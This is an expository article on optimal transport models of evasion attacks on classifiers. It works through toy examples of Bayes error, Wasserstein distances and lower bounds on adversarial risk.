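# Optimal transport models of evasion attacks: how moved class distributions limit what a classifier can decide

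## Evasion attacks, overlapping classes and optimal transport

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained classifier so that it gives a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or files into harmful and harmless. In an example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, misleading markings on the road may send a driverless car into oncoming traffic. The attacker can add these markings without access to the car's software.

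*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) describes attacks on image, object and speech recognition systems that add perturbations too faint for a person to notice. It also lists many proposed defences, most of which later failed against stronger attacks.

Poisoning is a different attack, and it comes earlier. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates the two by the stage at which the attacker acts. A poisoner interferes with training, by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. An evader leaves training alone and modifies the inputs that the finished model receives. To poison the car's software, one would slip mislabelled photographs of roads into the collection from which it learns. (Backdoor attacks need both: the attacker plants a pattern in the training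 data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model.)

The distinction matters for theory because a poisoned classifier may be bad simply because it learned from bad data. Evasion happens after training, so it can harm even a classifier that had perfect data and unlimited training. It therefore makes sense to ask how well the best possible classifier would do under evasion.

### Classes that overlap

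Some error exists even without an attacker, because the classes overlap. A much simplified version of the car's problem, with invented numbers, shows this. The software must decide whether a mark on the road is a lane line or a stray smear of paint, using only the mark's brightness on a scale from 0 to 4. Lane lines and smears are equally common. Ten typical marks of each kind fall on the scale as follows.

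| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane lines | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the smear row and the lane-line row by ten gives the two class distributions, meaning the distribution of inputs within each class. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A classifier minimizes that average by choosing, at each brightness, the class with more marks there: smear at 0 and 1, lane line at 3 and 4, and either at 2, where the counts tie. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest that any classifier can reach on unaltered inputs. A bigger network or a larger training set would not lower it, because brightness alone does not fully distinguish the two classes.

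At each level the Bayes classifier gets the smaller group wrong. That makes 4 errors in 20 marks, or 20%.

For two equally common classes with distributions p and q, the same count gives a Bayes error of ½ Σ min(p(x), q(x)), where Σ adds up over all inputs x. Total variation distance, TV, is the usual way to express this overlap. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap at all. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their difference, and p and q each add up to 1, so Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV. Hence

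Bayes error = ½(1 − TV).

For the road marks, the differences are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Half their sum is 0.6, and ½(1 − 0.6) is again 20%.

TV can also be defined as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. Brightness levels 3 and 4 together contain 70% of lane lines and 10% of smears, a gap of 0.6, and no other set has a larger gap. As Bhagoji and colleagues observe, a set with the largest gap gives an optimal test for telling the two distributions apart, so finding such a set is the same task as finding the best classifier.

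TV doesn't account for the distance between points. If all of one class lies at a single point and all of the other class lies at another, TV is 1, its maximum, however close together the two points are. Without an attacker, this value is appropriate, because any difference between the points lets a classifier separate the classes perfectly. But an attacker who can push inputs across the small gap can undo that separation, so a measure of overlap that accounts for such attackers must depend on distance.

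### Moving mass at least cost

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. In their textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), Peyré and Cuturi illustrate it with an operator who must move raw material from several warehouses to several factories. Warehouse i holds a_i units, factory j needs b_j units, and the cost function C_ij is what a haulage company charges to carry one unit from i to j.

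Gaspard Monge's 1781 version of the problem sends each warehouse's entire stock to a single factory. It may have no solution, because if there are more factories than warehouses, some factory receives nothing. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version allows the stock to be split. A transport plan, or coupling, is a table whose entry P_ij gives the amount sent from warehouse i to factory j. Each row must add up to what the warehouse holds and each column to what the factory needs. The cost of a plan is Σ P_ij C_ij, and the optimal transport cost is the lowest cost of any plan. When the total mass is 1, a plan is also a joint probability distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x follows p and y follows q.

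Suppose we want to turn the smears into the lane lines, and we measure a plan by the total number of brightness levels the marks move. An obvious plan is to sort both groups of ten from dullest to brightest and pair them in that order. The first four pairs are 0 with 1, 0 with 2, 0 with 2 and 0 with 3, and the last is 3 with 4. The marks move 20 levels in total, an average of 2 per mark.

We generally can't try every plan to see whether a cheaper one exists, but Kantorovich's dual problem offers a way to check. In the textbook's story, a vendor offers to take over the operator's haulage. The vendor charges f_i to collect a unit from warehouse i, wherever it is going, and g_j to deliver a unit to factory j, wherever it came from. The operator has no reason to agree if any route costs more this way than with the haulage company, so the vendor must keep f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every pair. Summing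 this inequality over all the units a plan moves shows that the vendor's total bill, Σ f_i a_i + Σ g_j b_j, is at most the cost of that plan. This is true of every plan, so the bill can't exceed the cost of the cheapest one. Kantorovich duality is the stronger statement that the highest bill the vendor can set under these constraints equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

The price functions f and g are the potentials. They can be negative, since the vendor may pay the operator for the right to collect, then recover the money on delivery. For the road marks, the vendor can charge −x to collect at brightness x and y to deliver at brightness y. The sum y − x never exceeds the distance |x − y|, so these prices are allowed. The bill is the average brightness of lane lines minus the average brightness of smears, 3 − 1 = 2. The plan above also costs 2, so no cheaper plan exists.

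The theory of evasion also relies heavily on matching upper and lower bounds. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, solve several cases this way. They propose a plan, which bounds a transport cost from above, and a classifier, which bounds it from below, then show that the two bounds are equal.

### Total variation as a transport cost

A classifier can play the part of the prices, which is easiest to see without an attacker. If the haulage charge is 1 for a move between any two different points, whatever the distance, and 0 for staying put, the cheapest plan is the one that moves the least mass. At any input x, a plan can leave at most min(p(x), q(x)) in place, because only p(x) starts there and only q(x) can end there. So at least 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x)) must move, which equals TV. A plan attains this minimum if it leaves the whole overlap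 in place and moves the surplus to where there is a shortage. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves the result for general distributions; its total variation norm is twice the TV used here, so a factor of ½ appears in its formula.

With the road marks, four out of ten smears stay where they are. The other six, four from brightness level 0 and two from level 1, move to brightness levels 3 and 4, at an average transport cost of 0.6 per smear.

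Suitable prices are a charge of 1 for each collection at levels 0 and 1, a refund of 1 for each delivery to those levels, and nothing for other collections or deliveries. No route then costs more than the haulage company would charge. The total bill is the share of smears at levels 0 and 1 minus the share of lane lines there, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the prices are optimal. They simply mark the levels at which the Bayes classifier answers "smear", so the solution of the dual problem is a best classifier written as a price list. The solution of the original problem pairs smears with lane lines that no classifier can tell apart.

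### Wasserstein distances

When the cost of a move is the distance d(x, y), the optimal transport cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W1. It is the average distance that mass travels under the optimal plan. For the road marks, W1 = 2.

Raising the distance to a power p ≥ 1 gives a family of such measures, where p is now a number rather than a distribution. Wp is the p-th root of the smallest average of d(x, y)^p that any plan achieves, and taking the root returns the result to units of distance. The larger p is, the more a few long moves count relative to many short ones. As p grows without limit, only the longest move counts, and Wp becomes W∞, the smallest distance δ such that one distribution can be turned into the other with no mass moving further than δ.

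An example from Pydi and Jog shows how much these numbers can differ. One class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the other is entirely at 0. There is only one transport plan, since all of the first class has to move to 0. The average distance moved is ½ and the longest is 1, so W1 = ½ and W∞ = 1. For values of p in between, Wp = (1/(p + 1))^(1/p), which is about 0.58 for p = 2, 0.79 for p = 10 and 0.95 for p = 100.

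Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a second description of W∞ that doesn't require a transport plan. It is the smallest δ such that, for every set of inputs A, one distribution puts no more mass on A than the other puts on the set of all points within δ of A. In the road example, four smears in ten have brightness 0, but only three lane lines in ten are within two levels of it, so at least one of those four smears must brighten by at least three levels. Pairing marks in order of brightness moves none of them by more than three levels, so W∞ = 3, while the average distance moved is 2.

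W∞ is awkward to compute because it is not the minimum of an average, and Peyré and Cuturi class it as a nonconvex problem that is hard both numerically and in theory. But Peyré points out that, for any fixed δ, checking whether some plan never moves mass further than δ is a convex problem. One can then search for the smallest δ that allows such a plan.

For evasion, the largest displacement is usually the relevant one. A limit on the average displacement would let an attacker leave most inputs alone and change a few drastically. The stricter, standard assumption is that no single input may move further than the attack budget ε, which is a limit on W∞.

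### How much error an attacker can force

An attacker might be able to shift the brightness of every mark on the road by one level, dulling lane lines and brightening smears. The rule that labels a mark "lane line" at brightness 3 or above got 20% of unaltered marks wrong. After the attack, it also labels smears that started at 2 as lane lines and lane lines that started at 3 as smears. It now gets three in ten smears and six in ten lane lines wrong, or 45% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This 45% is the rule's adversarial risk, its error rate under the worst allowed change to every input.

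So far, this applies to only one rule. A better rule might have held up, and much of the research on defences relies on that hope, but there is some reason to doubt it. NIST describes many advances in mitigation as empirical, adopted because they appear to work and without a proof of security, and notes that theorems limiting what widely used mitigations can achieve have begun to appear. When a defended classifier fails, we cannot tell from the attack success rate alone whether it was poorly trained or the attacker had made the classes impossible to tell apart.

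Separating these two explanations requires knowing R*, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on the given classes. Without an attacker, R* equals the Bayes error and is determined by total variation. With an attacker, it is determined by a different transport cost, which treats nearby inputs as interchangeable. One of the open questions that Pydi's thesis sets out to answer is how large the gap between R* and the Bayes error is, meaning how much the lowest achievable error rises once an attacker can move each class a little.

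## Writing an attack as a transport of class distributions

Total variation and the Wasserstein distances compare whole distributions, but an evasion attacker changes one input at a time. To apply transport theory to evasion, we first have to describe the attack as a change in the class distributions and check that the two descriptions are equivalent.

The usual definition of adversarial risk starts from single inputs and allows any loss ℓ(h(x), y), where h is the classifier and y is the true label of x. It averages the largest loss that the attacker can cause on each input:

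R_ε(h) = E[ sup ℓ(h(x′), y) ], with the supremum over all x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

(The supremum is the largest loss, or the value that the losses approach if no single x′ is worst.)

Under 0-1 loss, an input counts as an error if the attacker can move it to any point that the classifier labels wrongly. Take two equally common classes with distributions p and q, and let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the second class. The attacker succeeds on an input from the first class if it lies within ε of A, and on an input from the second class if it lies within ε of the complement Aᶜ. If A⊕ε stands for the set A thickened by ε, meaning all points within ε of some point of A, then

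R_ε = ½ [ p(A⊕ε) + q(Aᶜ⊕ε) ].

For the rule that outputs "lane line" at brightness 3 or above, A consists of levels 3 and 4. With a budget of one level, A thickens to levels 2 to 4 and Aᶜ to levels 0 to 3. The formula then gives ½(0.3 + 0.6), which is the 45% found before.

### From maps to new distributions

The supremum leaves the attacker's changes to each input implicit. We can make them explicit with a map for each class, which sends every input x of class y to a point f_y(x) at most ε away. In the road example, one map adds a level to every smear and another subtracts a level from every lane line.

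A map must send everything at one point to the same place, as in Monge's shipments. To remove this restriction, Pydi and Jog let the attacker randomise. For each class and each input, the attacker draws the new input from a probability distribution over replacements within ε of the original. Such a rule is called a Markov kernel. Randomising doesn't help the attacker against a fixed classifier, because an average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, but it does let the attacker produce more distributions. If every smear had brightness 0, a map would have to give them all the same brightness, while a kernel could leave half of them at 0 and move the other half to 1.

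We can also ignore the individual inputs and let the attacker choose, for each class, any new distribution within W∞ distance ε of the old one. Shifting all the road marks by one level gives the following counts.

| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smears after the attack | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lane lines after the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

We can read the rule's errors off this table without knowing where any particular mark started.

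Every map is a kernel that does not randomise, and every kernel within budget produces class distributions within W∞ distance ε of the originals. The risk under maps is therefore at most the risk under kernels, which is at most the risk under new distributions, as Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. The remaining task is to prove that the attacker gains nothing by randomising or by choosing the new distributions directly.

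### Why moving points and moving distributions force the same error

Pydi and Jog (2019) proved that, for any classifier, an attacker who moves points with a kernel causes the same risk as one who moves distributions within a W∞ ball.

One direction is that any kernel that respects the budget produces a new class distribution within W∞ distance ε of the old one. Applied to the original inputs of a class, the kernel gives a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′), which is a transport plan from the old class distribution to the new one. No pair in this plan is more than ε apart, and W∞ is the smallest value the longest move can take over all plans, so W∞ is at most ε. The risk is the same because the loss depends only on the altered input x′ and the label y.

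For the other direction, we start with a new class distribution within W∞ distance ε of the old one and look for a kernel that produces it. Because W∞ is defined as an infimum, it gives us a sequence of plans, the n-th of which moves no mass further than ε + 1/n, but we need a single plan that moves no mass further than ε. All the plans have the same two marginals (the old and the new distribution), and almost all the mass of both lies in some compact set, so mass can't escape to infinity along the sequence. By Prokhorov's theorem, some subsequence then converges to a limiting plan. For every m, the pairs at most ε + 1/m apart form a closed set, and every plan from the m-th on has all its mass there. The limiting plan must too, so it moves no mass further than ε. We then split it into the old distribution of x and the conditional distribution of x′ given x, which is the kernel. Doing this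 for each class completes the proof.

The two attackers still differ in that the one who moves distributions can draw x′ afresh once the label is known, with no link to the x it replaces. A classifier that sees only x′ can't detect this difference.

This proof defines risk using the kernel version. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, connect W∞ directly to the supremum. They show that, for any Borel function, the average of its largest value within ε of each input equals its largest average over all distributions within W∞ distance ε of the original. Borel functions include every loss used in practice, so the result covers both 0-1 loss and surrogate losses, which are smoother losses such as cross-entropy that training minimises in place of the error rate.

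### The attacker's transport cost

We can also express the budget as a haulage charge:

c(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and ∞ otherwise.

The transport cost is zero for moves up to distance ε and infinite for longer ones. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses this cost to turn a hard limit into a penalty. The attacker picks a new distribution of labelled inputs to maximise the classifier's loss minus the transport cost. An attack within the W∞ budget has zero cost and any other attack has infinite cost, so the penalty is equivalent to the limit. The transport plan here moves each class to its own altered version, not to the other class.

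The transport cost must also cover labels, because the mass being moved now consists of pairs (x, y). Kim and Kwon assign infinite cost to changing y. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, do the same in a version that penalizes the distance an input moves. If relabelling had no cost, the attacker could leave every input unchanged, give it a label that the classifier does not output, and force 100% error. The infinite cost also fixes the total mass of each class, so the attacker can't make smears more common than they were.

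The jump from 0 to ∞ can make the lowest adversarial risk change abruptly, as Kim and Kwon show with three equally common classes. Each class sits at a single point in the plane, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and distance is the horizontal plus the vertical separation. With ε = 1, the attacker can bring all three classes to the origin, so the classifier can only guess among them and is wrong two times in three. If the third point moves outwards by any amount, however small, the attacker can no longer merge it with either of the others, and the lowest adversarial risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3. A tiny error in measuring the data or stating ε can therefore change this risk a lot when classes lie almost exactly 2ε apart. Kim and Kwon get their statistical results by replacing the 0–∞ cost with smoother ones, such as (d(x, x′)/ε)^p with p > 1.

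### Sets without a probability

The formula for R_ε is a finite sum on a scale with five brightness levels, but on a continuous space it can be undefined. It uses the probability of the thickened set A⊕ε, and probability distributions normally assign probabilities only to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. In the 2021 conference version of *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that for every ε > 0 some Borel set A has a thickened set that is not Borel. If such an A is a classifier's decision region, the classifier's adversarial risk is undefined.

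They discuss three repairs. The simplest is to thicken A differently, by including every point whose distance to A, defined as the infimum over points of A, is at most ε. That set is always closed, hence Borel, but it can contain points from which the attacker can't reach A with a move of length at most ε. For example, if A is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε is at distance ε from A, yet every point of A is more than ε away from it. The repaired formula therefore allows the attacker moves slightly longer than ε.

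The second repair keeps the thickened set and extends the notion of a measurable set. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains why this works. For a Borel set A, the pairs (x, a) in which a belongs to A and lies within ε of x form a Borel set, and A⊕ε is the projection of that set onto the first coordinate. A projection of a Borel set need not be Borel, but it is universally measurable. This means that, for any finite measure, it lies between two Borel sets of equal measure, so its probability is unambiguous. With this extension, the adversarial risk of every Borel decision region is well defined.

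The third repair applies in Euclidean space and relies on volume. Pydi and Jog show that thickening A by "less than ε" and by "at most ε" gives two sets that differ by zero volume. A⊕ε lies between them, so its volume is well defined even when A is only Lebesgue measurable, which is a weaker condition than being Borel. If the class distributions have densities, the first repair then gives the same risk as the original formula.

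The paper's theorem is that the risk is well defined for Lebesgue measurable regions under any class distributions, but it appears to require the distributions to have densities. Let V be a subset of a line segment in the plane that has no well-defined length. V has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable in the plane. The set of points within Euclidean distance ε of V intersects the parallel segment at height ε in an exact copy of V. If one class is uniformly distributed on that parallel segment, the probability that the attacker succeeds on that class is undefined.

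This problem matters for R*, which is a minimum over all classifiers, including very irregular ones. It doesn't affect the risk of a typical neural network, whose continuous scores give open or closed decision regions, for which the original formula works. Pydi and Jog say that neglecting the problem has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work.

Once the risk is well defined, attacks written as maps, kernels or new distributions all give the same value as the original supremum for 0-1 loss and Borel decision regions. The best attack on the first class is a measurable map that moves every point of A⊕ε into A and leaves the rest in place, and the best attack on the second class does the same with Aᶜ.

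### An average budget is more generous

The equivalence depends on using W∞. If we limit only the average move, by requiring W1(p, p′) ≤ ε, the attacker keeps every earlier attack and may gain others, so the risk cannot fall.

Pydi and Jog show that it can rise strictly, using the pair of classes whose Wasserstein distances we compared earlier. One class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the other is entirely at 0. Suppose the classes are equally common and ε = 3/8. An attacker who moves points can bring the whole second class to 3/8, along with the three quarters of the first class that start at 3/4 or below. A classifier that assigns 3/8 to the first class gets the entire second class wrong, an error of 1/2, while one that assigns it to the second class gets three quarters of the first class wrong, an error of 3/8. So no classifier has an error below 3/8, and the rule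 that assigns inputs up to 3/8 to the second class and the rest to the first achieves this.

An attacker whose budget limits only the average move can do more. Halving every value in the first class leaves it spread evenly from 0 to ½, with an average move of ¼. Spreading the second class evenly over the same interval also takes an average move of ¼. The classes are then identical, so every classifier has an error of ½, and the attacker still has some budget left. If the budget instead limits each single move, making the classes identical takes a budget of ½, twice as much.

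Pydi and Jog print this example with ε = 3/4 and give 3/8 as the error forced by moving points. The error must be 1/2 for both kinds of attacker, because a budget this large allows every input of both classes to be moved to ½. Their own theorem on the lowest risk also gives 1/2. The printed answer fits a budget half as large.

It follows from this comparison that a lower bound on error under the per-input limit also holds under an average limit of the same size, and that an upper bound under the average limit also holds under the per-input limit. This is useful because average limits are easier to handle in training.

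### The security margin in signal forensics

Researchers in signal processing had described attacks as transport some years earlier. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, consider a defender who receives a long sequence of symbols and must decide whether it came from a normal source X or an anomalous source Y. In forensics, the sources might be a camera and a scanner. The attacker alters a sequence from Y to pass as one from X, subject to a limit on the average change per symbol.

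The defender in this game looks only at how often each symbol occurs, so an attack can be described by the share of the sequence it changes from each symbol i to each symbol j. A table of those shares is a transport plan. Barni and Tondi show that the defender can make both false alarms and missed attacks vanish exponentially fast as the sequence grows if and only if the earth mover's distance (the optimal transport cost) between the two sources exceeds the attacker's limit. They call this threshold the security margin. It stays the same if both players know the normal source only from training sequences that grow along with the test sequence.

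Their example with binary sources shows how an attacker differs from noise. Suppose X produces 1s 70% of the time and Y produces them 50% of the time. If every changed symbol costs 1, the security margin is the difference, 0.2. An attacker who turns 0s into 1s at a fifth of all positions makes Y look exactly like X. Random noise that flips each symbol with probability 0.2 changes as many symbols, but it turns as many 1s into 0s as 0s into 1s, so the output still has 50% 1s and the defender can still recognise it.

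Barni and Tondi also consider a limit on the change to any one symbol, which is closer to the usual model of evasion. They prove that when the symbols are numbers, pairing the two sources in increasing order minimises the longest move. The sources are then indistinguishable when this longest move, W∞, is within the limit. For the road marks, an attacker would need a limit of 2 levels on the average change, or 3 levels on the change to any one mark, to pass off a long run of smears as lane lines.

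In this game the attacker alters only one source. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) allows attacks on both and finds that only the sum of the two budgets matters when the distortion measure is a metric. The same is true of evasion, where an attacker who can move each of two inputs by up to ε can make them identical if they are at most 2ε apart.

The two problems still differ greatly. Over a long sequence, any remaining difference in the frequencies eventually reveals the source, so the defender is either nearly always right or unable to rely on the test. A classifier has to decide from a single input. Its reliability usually falls between these two extremes, and the security margin does not measure how large its error is.

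### What the attacker knows and whether the truth stays put

Frank and Niles-Weed state that the attacker in the evasion model knows both the classifier and the true label of each input. A minimax equality lets the attacker do equally well against the best classifier without seeing it first, but knowing the label can matter a lot. An attacker who could see the brightness of a road mark but not its kind would have to treat smears and lane lines of equal brightness alike. Against the earlier rule, the best such attack dulls the marks at level 3 and forces an error of 30%, compared with 45% for an attacker who knows the labels.

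Whether the stronger assumption is reasonable depends on the case. A spammer knows which messages are spam but has no reason to disguise ordinary mail, whereas in the model every class is under attack.

The model also assumes that ε is known and the same for every input. A limit computed for one ε does not hold for a smaller one, and the three-point example showed that even a small difference can matter.

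The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that the true label stays the same when the input changes. Pydi and Jog compare two definitions of risk from earlier work, for problems in which a function c gives the correct label of every input. If the label is fixed, the classifier h fails on x when some x′ within ε of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x). This is the 0-1 risk used so far, also called constant-in-the-ball or corrupted-instance risk. The alternative, called exact-in-the-ball or error-region risk, uses the correct label of x′ instead, so h fails on x when some x′ within ε of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

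The choice between them depends on the question the classifier has to answer. Whether a mark is a lane line depends on who painted it and why, so its label should stay fixed when dirt dulls it. Suppose instead that the classifier has to decide whether a mark has brightness 3 or more, because duller ones need repainting. Dulling a mark from 3 to 2 then changes the correct answer, and a classifier that reports the change is correct. With a budget of one level, the attacker can push five of the ten lane lines across the threshold, the two at level 2 and the three at level 3. A classifier that measures brightness perfectly therefore has a fixed-label risk of 50% and an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero.

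Under the second definition, the function c has zero risk whatever the budget. Transport theory therefore can't be used to derive a limit, and the only obstacle is the practical difficulty of learning c. The definition also requires each input to have a single correct label, so it doesn't apply to the original road problem, where half the marks at brightness 2 are smears and half are lane lines.

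For problems like that one, the fixed label is the better choice only while ε is small. An attacker with a large enough budget could alter an image of a cat until everyone agreed it showed a dog, and the model would still count "dog" as an error. A high R* at a large budget may therefore reflect changes to what the inputs show rather than mistakes by the classifier.

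## The lowest possible error with two classes

Two inputs of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn them into the same input. Under a distance budget, this happens when they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move each of them halfway. For two equally common classes with distributions p and q, let D_ε be the smallest share of mass left without a conflicting partner under any pairing of the classes. This is an optimal transport cost, with a haulage charge of 0 for distances up to 2ε and 1 for anything longer:

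D_ε(p, q) = min P[ d(x, x′) > 2ε ], with the minimum over all transport plans from p to q.

Unlike the plans behind the 0–∞ cost, this one moves one class onto the other. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog both proved that the lowest adversarial risk is

R* = ½(1 − D_ε(p, q)).

With ε = 0, only identical inputs conflict, so D_ε is total variation and R* is the Bayes error.

### Each conflicting pair costs an error

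Suppose the data consist of eight equally likely points on a line. Class 0 is at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class 1 is at 3, 4, 8 and 9. No two points coincide, so without an attack a classifier can classify all of them correctly. With ε = 1, five pairs conflict: 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 6–4 and 6–8.

The attacker can move both members of the pair 1–3 to 2. If the classifier answers "class 0" at 2, it gets the point from 3 wrong, and if it answers "class 1", it gets the point from 1 wrong. Answering at random doesn't help, because the two chances of error still add up to 1. So every classifier misclassifies, on average, at least one member of each conflicting pair.

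The five pairs don't necessarily require five errors, because a single error on the point 2 covers both 2–3 and 2–4. But pairs with no point in common need separate errors. The pairs 1–3, 2–4 and 6–8 are disjoint, so every classifier gets at least three of the eight points wrong. No larger set of disjoint pairs exists, because 0 and 9 conflict with nothing and the other six points can form at most three disjoint pairs.

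The same argument works for any two distributions. Let (x, x′) be a pair drawn from any transport plan between the classes. If x and x′ conflict, the chances of error on them add up to at least 1. Each class makes up half the data, so the adversarial risk is at least half the probability of drawing a conflicting pair. The plan with the most conflicting mass gives the strongest such bound, ½(1 − D_ε).

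A poorly chosen plan gives a weak bound. For example, pairing the eight points in increasing order, which minimises the longest move, gives the pairs 0–3, 1–4, 2–8 and 6–9. None of these pairs conflict, so the bound is zero.

### A classifier that loses no more than that

A classifier that answers "class 0" below 2.5 and "class 1" above it misclassifies only the points 2, 3 and 6 under attack. Its adversarial risk is 3/8. This matches the lower bound, so R* = 3/8 and D_ε = 1/4.

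For any finite set of equally common points, we can find such a classifier from the pairing. Suppose we start with the pairs 2–3 and 6–4, leaving 1 and 8 unpaired. The chain 1–3–2–4–6–8 alternates between conflicts outside the pairing and pairs inside it. If we replace the pairs in this chain with its other conflicts, we get 1–3, 2–4 and 6–8, which is one more pair. When no such chain connects an unpaired point of one class to an unpaired point of the other, the pairing is as large as possible.

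We can also use the chains to choose which points to give up. We keep every class 1 point that an alternating chain reaches from an unpaired class 1 point, and give up the class 0 points that conflict with those. We give up the rest of class 1 and keep the rest of class 0. Each pair loses exactly one member, we keep every unpaired point, and no two of the remaining points conflict. The classifier can therefore label everything within ε of a remaining point with that point's class.

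This is König's theorem (also called the König–Egerváry theorem): the largest number of disjoint pairs equals the smallest number of points needed to touch every conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their result for finite spaces is essentially the same theorem. Their general proof follows the same kind of chains through an optimal transport plan. If a chain linked unpaired mass in one class to unpaired mass in the other, re-pairing along it would lower the cost, so the plan would not be optimal.

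For the eight points, the recipe keeps all of class 0 and the point 9, and gives up 3, 4 and 8. If it starts from class 0 instead, it keeps all of class 1 and the point 0. The threshold at 2.5 is a compromise between these two classifiers, and all three have the same adversarial risk.

### From points to distributions

For general distributions, Strassen's theorem replaces König's. Let A be any closed set of inputs. Class 1 has mass q(A) there, and its conflicting partners can only come from the class 0 mass within 2ε of A, which is p(A⊕2ε). If q(A) is larger, every plan leaves the excess without a partner, so D_ε is at least q(A) − p(A⊕2ε). By Strassen's theorem, D_ε equals the largest such excess over all closed sets.

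The theorem is a case of Kantorovich duality in which the dual functions reduce to a set. García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *Adversarial Classification*, first prove that the dual function for the source distribution need only take values between 0 and 1. For each threshold s in that range, they then take the set of inputs where the function is above s. The dual objective for the original function is the average of the objectives for these sets, so at least one set does as well as the original function.

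To turn A into a classifier, answer "class 1" on A⊕ε and "class 0" elsewhere. The attacker can't move a class 1 input in A out of this region. A class 0 input is at risk only if it lies within ε of the region, and hence within 2ε of A. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

½ [ 1 − q(A) + p(A⊕2ε) ],

and choosing the best A brings this down to ½(1 − D_ε), which completes the proof. For the eight points, one best choice of A is everything from 3 upwards. It contains all of class 1, while three of the four class 0 points lie within 2 of it, so the excess is 1/4.

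In the road-mark example, the rule "lane line at brightness 3 or above" has an adversarial risk of 45% with a budget of one level. The calculation of W∞ showed that at least one smear in ten must move by three levels or more, so it has no conflicting partner. The other nine can all be paired. Three smears at level 0 pair with the lane lines at 1 and 2, the three at level 1 pair with the lane lines at 3, and the three at levels 2 and 3 pair with lane lines at 4. So D_ε = 0.1 and R* = 45%. The rule already has this risk, so no training method could improve on it against this attacker.

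We can also read D_ε as the smallest total variation distance that the attacker can leave between the classes. Bhagoji and colleagues build a plan from one class to the other by attacking the first class, matching the two attacked classes where they overlap, and then undoing the attack on the second class. With the eight points, the attacker can add 1 to every class 0 point and subtract 1 from every class 1 point. This moves class 0 to 1, 2, 3, 7 and class 1 to 2, 3, 7, 8, which leaves a total variation distance of 1/4. R* is the Bayes error of these attacked classes, 3/8.

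### Unequal class frequencies

If one class is more common than the other, no plan can pair all the mass. With each class distribution weighted by its frequency, w₀ or w₁, R* is the largest mass that can be paired in conflict when each input contributes no more than its weight. R* can't exceed the frequency of the rarer class, which is also the error of a classifier that always predicts the more common class.

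Suppose each class 1 point among the eight is now twice as common as each class 0 point, with weights of 2/12 and 1/12. The class 0 points with a conflict are 1, 2 and 6, and each can pair all of its mass, so R* = 3/12 = 1/4. The threshold at 2.5 is no longer the best, because it loses 2, 3 and 6, which have a total weight of 1/3. A threshold at 1.5 loses 1, 2 and 6 but no class 1 points, so its risk is 1/4.

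Optimal partial transport moves only as much mass as is worthwhile. Kim and Kwon derive it for attackers who incur a cost for each move. The attacker gains one unit of error for every unit of paired mass, minus the cost of bringing the two inputs together, so a pair is worth making only if that cost is below 1. With the 0–∞ cost, bringing two inputs together has zero cost if they conflict and is impossible otherwise, so the problem becomes finding the largest conflicting mass. Kim and Kwon also point out that an isolated extra point can hold the surplus mass, which turns the problem back into ordinary transport.

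García Trillos and Murray use a different device. They compare the data distribution ν with a copy ν^S in which every label has been swapped. Both have total mass 1, so a full transport plan exists whatever the class frequencies. A move costs 0 if it goes no further than 2ε and keeps the label, and 1 otherwise. Since labels in the copy are swapped, a free move always links two inputs that originally had different classes. The result is

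R* = ½ − ½ T(ν, ν^S),

where T is the transport cost. Each conflicting pair counts twice, once in each direction. In the example just given, free moves account for a mass of 1/2, so T = 1/2 and R* = 1/4 again.

### When no classifier beats a guess

For equally common classes, R* reaches ½ when D_ε = 0. Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when the W∞ distance between the classes is at most 2ε. If it is, some plan moves no mass further than 2ε, so every input has a conflicting partner and D_ε = 0. Conversely, if D_ε = 0, there is a sequence of plans from which the earlier limiting argument produces a single plan that moves no mass further than 2ε.

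The road marks have W∞ = 3, so an attacker who can shift brightness by one and a half levels can make the classes indistinguishable. For the eight points W∞ = 6, because either 8 or 9 has to pair with a point at least as far away as 2. R* is 0 when the attacker's budget ε is below ½. It rises to 1/8 at ε = ½ and to 3/8 at ε = 1, then stays there until it jumps to ½ at ε = 3.

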